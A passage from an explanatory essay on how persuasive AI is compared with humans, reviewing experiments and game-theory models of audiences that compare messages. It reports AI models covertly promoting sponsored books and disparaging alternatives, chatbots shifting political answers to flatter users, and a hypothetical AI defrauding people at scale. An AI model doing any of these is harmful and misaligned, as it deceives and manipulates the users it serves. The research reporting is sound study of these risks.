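When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on policy opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The AI was still ahead of the humans, but by only 1.5 points. In the donation experiment, people received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they donated.

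Some of the AI's effect was real persuasion, since people who had only been polite or careless would have had no reason to keep the new opinion for months. The AI also kept a slightly larger share of its effect than the humans did. Hackenburg and colleagues had thought the reverse might happen, because long, rapid messages leave people less time to think of objections, and opinions formed without much thought tend to fade sooner.

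But the gap between the experts and the AI was much smaller months later than on the day. That gap could decide a council vote next week, but a single conversation with either would hardly matter to an election ten months away. The effect might last longer if people talked to the persuader repeatedly, as many already do with chatbots, but these experiments didn't test that.

The participants were also willing to listen, since they had signed up for a paid study and typically stayed for 14 minutes. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts that AI is superhuman at persuasion "on paper" but argues that this has not carried over to the real world, because AI can't make people pay attention. Human persuaders have much the same problem. If most people close the chat after one message, even a perfect persuader can't do much better than a good one.

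### Acting against self-interest

The experiments show that expert humans were well below the limit for changing strangers' opinions on policy in a text chat. They don't test Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower prediction about getting people to act against their own self-interest.

People give up nothing by agreeing with a policy in a survey. The donations did cost them money, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to a similar test in an earlier study of dangerous AI abilities, where participants could give up a £20 bonus to charity. They argued that people often donate of their own accord, so the test shows little about whether AI could talk somebody into something dangerous. A £1 bonus is an even weaker test, because somebody who gives 21p of it to a children's charity has lost almost nothing and may be glad to have done it.

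The prediction is also more plausible when a lot is at stake. With the energy company's ten-year contract, even a perfect persuader could get only about three points more than a fully accurate check would, which leaves little room for AI to beat a human expert. So AI could easily beat experts by several points in a policy chat but by almost nothing when the listener's savings are at risk.

That reasoning assumes a rational listener and an honest persuader. But fraudsters persuade people to hand over their savings, sometimes after months of affectionate messages. This takes time and patience, and an AI could keep up thousands of such conversations at once without getting bored. Narayanan and Kapoor say it isn't clear how much to allow for limited human patience. If an AI defrauded more people than a trained criminal could, only because it never gave up, their prediction would be wrong unless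 the comparison made that allowance.

A fair test would ask listeners to do something plainly bad for them, and would give human teams prepared text so they could match the AI's output. No ethics committee would let researchers talk people out of their savings, but researchers could give participants £50 to keep, then have humans and AI systems try to persuade them to stake it on a bet that loses money on average.

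## Whether skill carries over between audiences, issues and outcomes

If the information-heavy method that beat the expert persuaders works everywhere, a system needs to master few separate skills. But that experiment covered only ten British policies, discussed by text chat, and other experiments have varied the audience, the issue and the request much more widely.

A persuader's rank can carry over between audiences, issues and outcomes even when their approach and the size of their effect don't. Imagine a doctor who is the most persuasive person in town on any medical subject. She is patient with older people and blunt with younger ones, and she gets nearly everybody to accept a vaccine but hardly anybody to give up drinking. The aggregation argument, which holds that one system could equal the best persuader everywhere, is mainly about rank. The ceiling reply is about the size of the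 effect, so evidence for one need not count against the other.

### Changing the audience

If audiences respond to different approaches, a persuader gains by matching the approach to the audience. The gain from tailoring is

gain = (average effect if each audience gets the approach that works best on it) − (average effect of the best single approach).

In the town with the petition, it was 50 − 27 = 23 points.

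In 2022, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues used political video adverts to measure the gain from tailoring. They published the experiments in 2023, and MIT News describes them in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. More than 23,000 people first saw either one of many adverts or, as a control, basic information about a policy. Some adverts promoted a US immigration bill and others a universal basic income. The researchers used the results to train a model to predict which advert would work best on each kind of viewer. They then showed each of more than 5,000 new people either the best-performing advert overall, a random advert, the model's pick for them, or the basic information.

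Adverts the model picked using one fact about each viewer, such as their party, were up to 70% more effective than the best single advert. Using more facts, such as the viewer's age and moral values, didn't help further. The gain differed a lot between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign.

Further detail didn't help, perhaps because people in the same party respond to the same adverts. Or perhaps they respond differently, but the researchers had too little data to find out how. With 20 adverts and 100 kinds of viewer, for example, 11,500 people per policy would leave about six for each combination. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that a company selling goods on Facebook can see who buys and keep improving its targeting, but that reliable data on voters' attitudes and decisions are much harder to get.

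AI systems that write their own tailored messages have done worse. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), messages GPT-4 tailored to readers' political and demographic traits were not clearly more persuasive than its best untargeted message. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) reports that AI moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points, and that a single generic message did about as well as customised ones. Personal information also added little in the *Science* study.

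A likely reason is that GPT-4 had to guess what would appeal to a reader of a given age and party, whereas the model that Tappin and colleagues trained had data on which adverts had persuaded similar people. If so, tailoring works only when the persuader has feedback from each audience, and collecting that feedback is the main expense.

Matching an advert to the viewer's personality seems to help a little. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024) estimates that, out of every 100,000 people, a good match would persuade 2,490 more than a typical mismatch, and the best match would persuade 11,405 more than the worst. But these figures come from people's ratings of how persuasive an advert was, and someone can rate an advert highly without changing their mind. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and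 colleagues (2025) tested pop-up warnings in three studies, and the tailored adverts still did better.

Other research suggests that audiences hardly differ in how they respond. In *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 adverts on 34,000 people in 59 experiments, repeating the study every week during the 2016 US presidential campaign. The effects were small whatever the advert's message, whoever had paid for it and whichever party the viewer supported. Jacobs-Harukawa (2021), in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, points out that small, uniform effects are hard to reconcile with the claim that targeted campaigns can swing elections.

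The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a 70% increase in a small effect is also small. If the best single advert raises support by 1 point, the tailored one raises it by 1.7, and a researcher could easily miss the difference. Voters had also heard a lot about Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump by 2016, and probably much less about a particular immigration bill. An average can also hide opposite effects in different groups. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* cites a large field experiment in which social media campaigns had no average effect on turnout but did affect particular groups.

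### Fewer skills to learn, but less to win by learning them

Small gains from tailoring make the aggregation argument easier to defend and less alarming. Suppose a campaign's best single advert raises support by 4 points, choosing the advert by party increases that to 6.8, and tailoring in more detail adds nothing. The system then needs only three versions, one each for Democrats, Republicans and independents. At the invented prices used earlier, comparing two adverts costs about £5,000 per audience, so testing would cost about £15,000 for three audiences and nearly £500,000 for 100 narrower ones, with the same 6.8-point gain.

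A system could therefore master every audience with fairly little effort, but it would be only 2.8 points ahead of a persuader who used the single best advert on everybody. People who expect a machine to find each person's secret weakness are assuming a much larger gain from tailoring than these experiments found.

The small gain from tailoring gives sceptics little support, though. It comes from comparing approaches that somebody has already tried, so a better general approach could still be much more persuasive in every case. When AI out-persuaded the experts, it did better than they did with almost every group of listeners because it had a method that worked on nearly all of them.

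### Changing the issue

Many campaign professionals have theories about what persuades voters, for example that attack adverts work or that ordinary people make the best messengers. If those theories were true in general, a persuader could learn them once and use them in every election.

Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, tested many of them on an unusually good dataset. In 2018 and 2020, 51 Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns paid a company called Swayable to test their adverts. Viewers saw either a campaign advert or a public service announcement, for example about smoking, and then said how likely they were to vote for the candidate. The researchers analysed all 146 experiments, which covered 617 adverts and more than 500,000 people, so campaigns could not leave out adverts that had failed.

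| Elections | Average advert's effect (points) | Standard deviation between adverts | Best of ten adverts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, below the presidency | 2.3 | 1.4 | 4.5 |
| 2020, below the presidency | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.4 |

The last column gives the estimated effect of the best of ten adverts, assuming that effects follow a bell curve and the campaign could identify the best one with certainty. In the presidential race, knowing exactly which advert to run would have gained the campaign about half a point. An advert is often 50% better than average, but the average effect is so small that this adds very little.

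Students then coded each advert for features such as its tone, its messenger and the emotions it appealed to. Hewitt and colleagues checked 39 times whether a feature predicted success consistently from one set of elections to another, and found only one case where it did. In 2020, "pushy" adverts did more to improve viewers' opinions of the candidate in both sets of races, but they didn't reliably win more votes. One success in 39 could easily be luck, and pushiness was also one of the features the coders agreed on least.

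This casts doubt on the aggregation argument's premise that human specialists have skills worth copying. A system that learned everything political consultants believe about adverts might have learned very little, because much of it doesn't hold at the next election. Testing does carry over. In any contest, a campaign can make several adverts, try them on voters and run the best one. Hewitt and colleagues estimate that it would be worth spending 10% to 13% of a typical Senate campaign's media budget on this. A system that could test cheaply could use that skill everywhere, but it would have to repeat the tests for each election and would gain only a point or two from them.

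The evidence on AI persuaders gives more support to the idea of a general ability. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people. The issues were whether to raise the US minimum wage to $15 an hour and whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. In the second experiment, run in November 2025, each model argued against the participant's existing view. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of people holding the position the model argued for.

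| Model | Immigration | Minimum wage | Arguing for the policies | Arguing against them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3 | 16.7 | 26.2 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5 | 15.8 | 14.5 | 20.9 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.2 | 13.6 | 20.7 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4 | 12.0 | 10.7 | 16.9 | 7.9 |

The models ranked in the same order on both issues. In the first experiment, with three older models and Grok 4, the order was the same except that Grok 4 and GPT-4.1 swapped the last two places. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model's persuasive ability is general and not tied to one issue. This is probably right, but the evidence is limited. Two random orderings of four models would match one time in 24, and both issues are well-known American political disputes.

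The effects were also about twice as large when the models argued for the policies as when they argued against them. Even the weakest model did better arguing for them than the strongest did arguing against. The researchers didn't assign the direction at random, so the two groups of participants held different views, and the models may also have been better at making the liberal case. The models' ranking carried over almost perfectly, as the aggregation argument implies, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the case, which is consistent with the ceiling reply.

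The best approach didn't carry over even from one model to another. In the *Science* study, telling a model to rely on information was the most successful of eight instructions. The same instruction later raised Claude's effect from 17.4 points to 20.3 but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. So a developer can't assume that the best instruction for one model will work for another.

### Other subjects and countries

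Most of this research is about politics, and results on other topics vary a great deal. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies that compared AI with human persuaders, covering 17,422 participants and 12 comparisons. On average, AI was more persuasive by a negligible 0.02 standard deviations. That average is out of date because the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7, but the variation between results is still informative, since about 76% of it was more than chance would explain.

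No single factor accounted for the real differences between studies, but 82% of them were explained by a combination of three: the model, the subject, and whether people read one message or had a conversation. With only 12 results and three factors that each have several categories, a figure that high is easy to get. Every health comparison used a single message and every comparison involving Claude used a conversation, so nobody can tell from these studies whether health is a hard subject for AI or single messages are a weak format.

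Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* avoids part of this problem by testing one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on three subjects with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants discussed a public policy, some divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky investment fund, and some chose between two invented food supplements. The model argued for one side, and a control group read cards that also favoured one side, so the experiments measured how much more persuasive the model was than a short one-sided text.

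The AI had a large advantage in finance, a smaller one in public policy and the smallest in health. In the health experiments, the AI given a goal but no instruction to use manipulative tactics was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. The researchers concluded that success in one subject doesn't predict success in another.

Some of the difference may come from the cards. The cards in the health experiments presented comments from focus groups and were more persuasive than those on the other subjects, which left the AI less room to outperform them. Participants also found the AI more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, perhaps because of its safety training. The low health score is therefore weak evidence that AI can't become much more persuasive about health. It does show that a model that is good at influencing investment choices may not be as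 good at influencing health choices, at least without further training.

Results also differed between countries. Twenty-two of the 24 comparisons between India and one of the other two countries were statistically significant, while most of those between Britain and the United States were not. But these tests compared how often people changed their minds or acted, not how much the AI added to the cards. Indian participants may just be more willing to sign a petition or spend a bonus, regardless of who asks.

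In health and public policy, the Indian participants were more likely than others to commit to some action, even though their existing beliefs strengthened less often. Whether India seemed the harder audience therefore depended on whether success was measured by beliefs or by signatures and money.

### From agreeing to acting

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether skill at persuading people to agree with a petition carries over to persuading them to sign it. In two experiments, 14,779 British adults either talked with an AI about a real petition, such as one on protecting trees or changing the voting system, or had a neutral conversation as a control. The researchers asked how far participants supported the petition, then let them sign it with their name and email address.

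AI was good at getting signatures. It raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the versions that changed attitudes most weren't the ones that collected the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. Across eight persuasion strategies in the second, it was 0.18. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two effects rose together perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated.)

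These correlations are much less certain than they look, because each rests on so few points. By the usual approximation, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6 in the first experiment and from −0.6 to 0.8 in the second. The experiments are a reason not to assume a close link between changing minds and getting people to act, but they don't show that there is no link.

There is stronger evidence that a method's effectiveness depends on the outcome. Telling the AI to give facts about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for a petition, but it was the worst of the eight ways to get people to sign. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 21.2 for helping people plan when and how they would act and 20.6 for leading them through a series of small commitments. In both experiments, the versions from which people said they learned more also changed attitudes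 more (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85), but how much people said they learned had no detectable connection with signing.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the two effects occurred mostly in different people. The AI changed the attitudes of those who hadn't supported the petition, but it mainly increased signing among those who already had. This makes sense because someone who already wants to protect trees has little need for more facts about them and may only need a reason to sign now, while an opponent has to change their mind before signing.

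So a persuader who is superb at changing opinions may have to learn a separate skill to change behaviour, which would make the list of skills longer. AI's lead over experts on policy opinions wouldn't by itself imply a lead in getting people to act, although AI did beat the canvassers at raising money. But the choice of strategy made little difference to signing, and even the worst of the eight strategies worked well, so there may not be much of a separate skill to learn.

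One of the eight strategies amounts to a small test of the aggregation argument. The researchers described the other seven to the AI and let it use any combination, so it had to choose techniques that suited the person it was talking to. This strategy did best, raising signing by 23.7 points. The seven single strategies averaged about 19 points, and the best of them reached 21.2.

Having every technique was therefore worth about 2.5 points more than having only the best one. With roughly 1,000 people in each group, a difference that small could be due to chance. The experiment tested techniques rather than whole persuasive skills, and a system that had learned from feedback might have chosen among them better. Still, if mastering many skills had the dramatic effect some people expect, the experiment should have shown at least some sign of it.

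### Choosing a book

Selling a product is very different from changing a political opinion. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 American readers choose an e-book from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers randomly picked a fifth of the books to count as sponsored, without telling most participants. Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top, and others talked to one of five AI models.

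| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book (%) |
|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4 |
| AI, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8 |
| AI told to promote sponsored books | 61.2 |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5 |
| AI told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7 |

The models promoted the sponsored books without special training in selling, and their methods were quite unlike the fact-filled conversations that change policy opinions. They praised the sponsored books in superlatives and used less analytical language about them. They also described the other books briefly or added warnings about them, and Salvi and colleagues found that people were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the models did more of this. This supports the aggregation argument, because a general-purpose system can evidently switch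 from arguing about policy to selling without being trained separately for it.

The five models did about equally well, with no sign of the ranking that Chen and colleagues found in politics. But only about 80 people talked to each model under each set of instructions, so even a gap of 15 points between two models could have gone unnoticed. The experiment also had no human salesperson, so it can't show whether the models were better than people at selling books.

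A shift of nearly 39 points is far larger than any of the effects on political opinions, but a choice of book is also much easier to influence. The readers were going to pick a book anyway, and they saw only the ones the AI chose to show them. Controlling the options can have a large effect when people have no strong preference, as was probably the case here with thousands of books the readers hadn't read.

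After choosing a book, people could keep it or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, and whether the AI had persuaded them to choose it made no detectable difference. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuasion was genuine, since people valued the books the AI had promoted as much as others valued books they had found themselves. The AI could therefore change which book people wanted without making them detectably more willing to give up a dollar for it. However, nobody had told the AI to persuade people to keep their books, so the experiment leaves open how many more would have done so if it had tried.

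## What happens when audiences compare messages

When the energy company sent each audience its own message, its best overall result was the combination of its best results with each audience. The aggregation argument relies on adding up persuasive skills in the same way. Adding them up is valid only if what the company tells one audience doesn't affect another, but people talk to their neighbours, post screenshots and go to the same public meetings.

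Private persuasion means telling each audience something different in confidence, while public persuasion means telling all of them the same thing. Which one works better depends largely on whether listeners have any evidence besides the persuader's word.

### One speaker and two listeners

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) studies claims that cost nothing to make and that nobody can check. In one example, a company wants a rating agency to think it is doing well and its union to think it is doing badly. Neither should believe what the company says in private, because it would tell each one the same thing whether it was doing well or badly.

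Suppose the company has to make one statement to both audiences. The payoffs below come from *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* (Battaglini and Makarov, 2010), which tests the theory with a laboratory game.

| | From the agency | From the union | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good year, company tells the truth | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Good year, company lies | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Bad year, company tells the truth | 0 | 30 | 30 |
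| Bad year, company lies | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The company would like to lie to the agency in a bad year and to the union in a good year. But in either year the company does better overall by telling both the truth, so both can believe a public statement. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

A second audience can also destroy trust, an effect called subversion. Imagine a general who gains 10 if an ally knows where the next attack will come, and 15 if the enemy gets it wrong. The ally can believe the general in private. If the enemy is listening too, the general gains more by lying to both (15) than by telling both the truth (10), so the ally can no longer rely on the announcement. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a letter of recommendation, which may be less honest if the person it describes will read it.

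In both examples, a public statement is credible if the speaker gains at least as much from honesty as from lying across both audiences combined, whatever the truth is. A speaker who would be honest with each audience alone would therefore also be honest with both together. In a related result on collective decisions, *Going Public* (2026) finds that, with a given test, a persuader can achieve through public messages anything they could achieve through private ones. So a system that nobody had reason to trust in private might be more persuasive in public, and testing it on each audience separately would then underestimate its persuasive ability.

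In *Lobbying with two audiences*, Koessler (2008) found that when speakers can prove their claims, mutual discipline disappears and mutual subversion becomes possible, meaning that each audience would learn the whole truth alone but not together. Suppose the company can either publish audited accounts or stay silent. If only the agency is watching, the company publishes after a good year, so silence implies a bad one. The reverse is true if only the union is watching. If both are watching, and the company always cares most about hiding the truth from whichever audience would take it badly, it stays silent every year and neither audience learns anything. Koessler found that in such cases the speaker is always better off communicating publicly.

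Battaglini and Makarov had 48 Princeton students play games of this kind. A sender saw whether a hidden state was heads or tails and sent a message to one or two receivers, who then chose an action. In the mutual discipline game, senders told the truth 43% of the time when messaging one receiver alone, 62.5% when messaging the other alone, and 94% when sending both the same message. In the subversion game, the first receiver acted on the message 97% of the time when it was private and 22% when the second receiver also got it.

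Receivers in the subversion game overreacted, since senders still told the truth 80% of the time. In another game, the first receiver's presence gave the sender good reason to be honest with the second. Senders told the truth 92% of the time, but the second receiver believed them only 17% of the time. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that these players focused on their own conflict with the sender and ignored the other receiver. Such mistakes became less common with practice, but they suggest that people may not believe a public speaker as much as the theory predicts.

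### Three buyers and one leak

A persuader who can commit to an honest procedure, as the prosecutor did with his investigation, usually does better with private messages than with public ones. *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion* (Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang, 2024) shows how fragile that advantage can be.

In their example, a seller knows whether a product is good or bad and decides which of three buyers to recommend it to. The buyers know the seller's procedure, but differ in how much bad advice they will tolerate:

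- The first buyer follows recommendations even if the seller recommends bad products as often as good ones.
- The second follows them only if the seller recommends bad products at most half as often as good ones.
- The third follows them only if the seller recommends bad products at most a thousandth as often.

These are the single-audience limits in another form. After production costs, the seller earns 0.5 from one sale, 1.29 from two and 2.13 from three.

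The best private scheme recommends a good product to everybody. If the product is bad, the seller recommends it to the first buyer alone 50% of the time, to the first two 49.9% of the time and to all three 0.1% of the time. Each buyer gets exactly as much bad advice as they will tolerate, so the seller reaches all three ceilings at once. The average payoff from a bad product is

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.499 × 1.29 + 0.001 × 2.13 ≈ 0.9.

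Now suppose the other two buyers learn whether the third, who is the most cautious, got a recommendation. Since the seller recommends a good product to everybody, a missing recommendation proves that the product is bad, and the other two refuse to buy. The seller can then sell a bad product only in the 0.1% of cases where all three got a recommendation, so the payoff falls to about 0.002.

The seller can prevent this by making a missing recommendation less informative. Haghtalab and colleagues have the seller toss a separate coin for each buyer when the product is good, so some buyers get no recommendation even then. When the product is good, a buyer who sees two messages therefore sees each possible pair a quarter of the time. To stay within the buyers' limits, the seller can recommend bad products only a quarter as often as before. The seller's payoff from a bad product is then about 0.22,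 even when messages leak.

A simpler defence is to never recommend anything to the most cautious buyer, so that the lack of a recommendation gives no information. The table compares these schemes with telling every buyer the truth, using the same payoffs.

| Seller's scheme | Good product, no leak | Bad product, no leak | Bad product, third buyer leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best private scheme | 2.13 | 0.90 | 0.002 |
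| Designed to survive any one leak | 0.94 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| No recommendations to the third buyer | 1.29 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Telling everybody the truth | 2.13 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme designed to survive a leak, worth 0.22, guarantees that anyone who gets a recommendation will still follow it after any single leak. Giving up on the third buyer looks much better but doesn't provide that guarantee. If the second buyer leaks instead, the first will sometimes ignore a recommendation, and the payoff from a bad product falls to 0.65.

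Haghtalab and colleagues measure the cost of that guarantee for larger groups with a ratio they call the price of robust persuasiveness:

PoRP(*k*) = OPT(private) ÷ OPT(*k*).

OPT(private) is the persuader's best average payoff when nobody leaks. OPT(*k*) is the best average payoff from recommendations that people would still follow after seeing up to *k* other people's messages. A price of 4 means that the guarantee costs three-quarters of the payoff. With *n* listeners, the price in the worst case is

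Θ(min{2^*k*, *n*}),

where min means the smaller of the two numbers and Θ means "in proportion to, give or take a constant factor". The price roughly doubles with each extra message that people may see, until it is in proportion to the number of listeners. By then, in the worst cases, private persuasion with the guarantee is hardly better than public persuasion. For 1,000 listeners, this takes only about ten leaked messages per person, since 2^10 is 1,024.

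The penalty is largest when losing one listener can ruin the whole plan, as in a merger that needs every shareholder's consent. If each additional listener is worth less than the one before, the penalty grows only in proportion to *k*.

### Why separate ceilings don't simply add up

The joint ceiling is the largest total effect a persuader can have on several audiences that may compare messages. It can be lower than the sum of the separate ceilings, as it is for the three buyers. A system with perfect skill in every case may therefore be unable to use all those skills at once.

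The difference can decide an election. *Targeted Advertising in Elections* (Titova, 2024) studies a challenger who needs votes from two groups with opposite wishes. Suppose a candidate for mayor has a tax plan that is equally likely to fall anywhere from a large cut (−1) to a large rise (1), where 0 is the present tax. One group of voters wants a small cut, to −0.2, and the other wants a rise to 0.4. The candidate may leave things out but may not lie.

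If the plan is between −0.4 and 0.2, the candidate can tell the first group that, and tell the second group that it is between −0.4 and 0.8. Both statements are true, and each is just favourable enough to win that group's votes. The candidate can win over the first group for 30% of possible plans and the second for 60%. The candidate wins the election when both groups vote in favour, which happens 30% of the time.

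If everybody sees both adverts, the candidate can't win. All the voters then believe the same thing about the plan, and no shared belief can make the plan look better than the present tax both to people who want lower taxes and to people who want higher ones. Titova therefore recommends publishing every advert that a campaign sends.

Separate ceilings can also understate how often a persuader can win over enough of a group. *Persuasion Gains and Losses from Peer Communication* (Kerman, Tenev and Zabarnyi, 2025) describes a company that needs five of nine clients to adopt its software. Each client initially thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the software is good and will adopt it if that chance rises to at least a half, so the ceiling for each client is two-thirds. The company recommends good software to everybody. If the software is bad, the company recommends it to five randomly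 chosen clients 90% of the time and otherwise to nobody. The company gets at least five clients 93% of the time, even though each client adopts only two-thirds of the time.

If all nine clients share their messages, the company's chance falls to 67%. If four pairs share and the ninth client talks to nobody, it is 89%. If the clients form a circle and each shares with both neighbours, it rises to 93%, so more conversation among the clients can help the company.

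*Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2022) explains why. A persuader can do as well as in private unless some listener sees everything another listener sees. The two members of a pair see the same messages, but everybody in the circle misses something that each neighbour sees. The persuader can use those gaps by splitting information into coded pieces that mean nothing until combined, as cryptographers do when they split a secret among several people.

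This limits the theory that leaks defeat persuaders, but it would be hard to use because the persuader has to know exactly who talks to whom, and the listeners have to combine the pieces correctly. A council campaign could hardly do this with leaflets. Haghtalab and colleagues assume that the persuader doesn't know in advance who will leak to whom, which is closer to the situation of someone whose messages may end up on social media.

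Leaks also do less damage when each message is about a different fact. If one retired voter's energy check shows that the cheap night tariff would suit her, her neighbour learns little from it about his own bills. But listeners who compare results can catch a lying company much more easily. An honest company following its best scheme would give 60% of retired voters a positive result, so ten neighbours would all get one only about 0.6% of the time. If the company had secretly marked every household as suitable, all ten would always get one.

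### How often people compare

Most people probably never compare their private conversations with AI systems. These systems already give people different answers to the same political question, and users have no easy way of noticing. For *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) held 7,500 conversations with six systems, using scripted users who differed only in their politics. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT adopted each user's view, while xAI's Grok accommodated conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers. Google's Gemma refused to take a position with anyone. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten language models on ten political topics and likewise found that models shifted their answers towards the user's stated ideology.

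These systems were probably agreeing with users to flatter them, which doesn't change their minds. But the studies show that one system can tell many people different things about one issue. They also show that a researcher can compare the messages by posing as many different users, so the audience doesn't have to. Such an audit can go out of date quickly, though. Timoneda found that an older version of Grok had accommodated liberals on abortion as well.

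Occasional leaks may not matter much. Haghtalab and colleagues studied the case where randomly chosen people pass their messages to one other person. A persuader who plans for this loses at most a fixed share of the payoff, however many people leak. The loss can be much larger if the leaked messages reach everybody, as when a screenshot goes viral.

Even a small risk that a message reaches the wrong audience may outweigh the benefit of tailoring it, since experiments have mostly found that benefit to be small. *Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity* (Hersh and Schaffner, 2013) found that voters rarely preferred appeals aimed at their own group to general ones. Voters outside the target group who saw such an appeal penalised the candidate enough to cancel the gains from targeting. A campaign that sends renters a promise meant for pensioners could therefore do no better than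 if it had sent everybody the same leaflet.

### Vague messages

A persuader can also avoid contradictions by saying very little. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss with two candidates for one promotion, each of whom will leave if she learns that the other will get it. If each has about an even chance and cares a lot about the promotion, the boss can keep both by revealing nothing.

Voters often tolerate vagueness too. In survey experiments with a representative sample of American adults, Tomz and Van Houweling (2009) found that, on average, ambiguous policy positions did not put voters off and may have attracted them. People who were unsure of their own views or didn't mind risk tended to like ambiguity in candidates with no party label.

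But vagueness is least effective on the issues people care about most. *Too Important to Ignore* (2022) reports a survey experiment in which, the more important an issue was to voters, the more they penalised ambiguity and the less likely they were to assume that a vague politician agreed with them. Vagueness also provides no evidence, so it does little to persuade an audience that needs convincing. The boss keeps both employees only because they were already inclined to stay. If one of them had thought her chances were poor, she would have left unless the boss gave her a reason to stay.

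### Saying the same true things to everybody

A persuader who tells everyone the same true things loses nothing if the messages leak. This matters for AI because the systems that beat the expert persuaders relied mainly on information. If two of their listeners had compared conversations, they might have found that they were told different facts, but this would have done the persuader little harm unless the claims were false or left out something important.

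Such a persuader loses whatever private persuasion could have added, which may not be much. In the three-buyer example, telling everyone the truth earns as much as any other scheme when the product is good, and nothing when it is bad. On average, it earns more than the scheme designed to survive a leak if more than about 16% of products are good, and more than giving up on the most cautious buyer if more than about 52% are.
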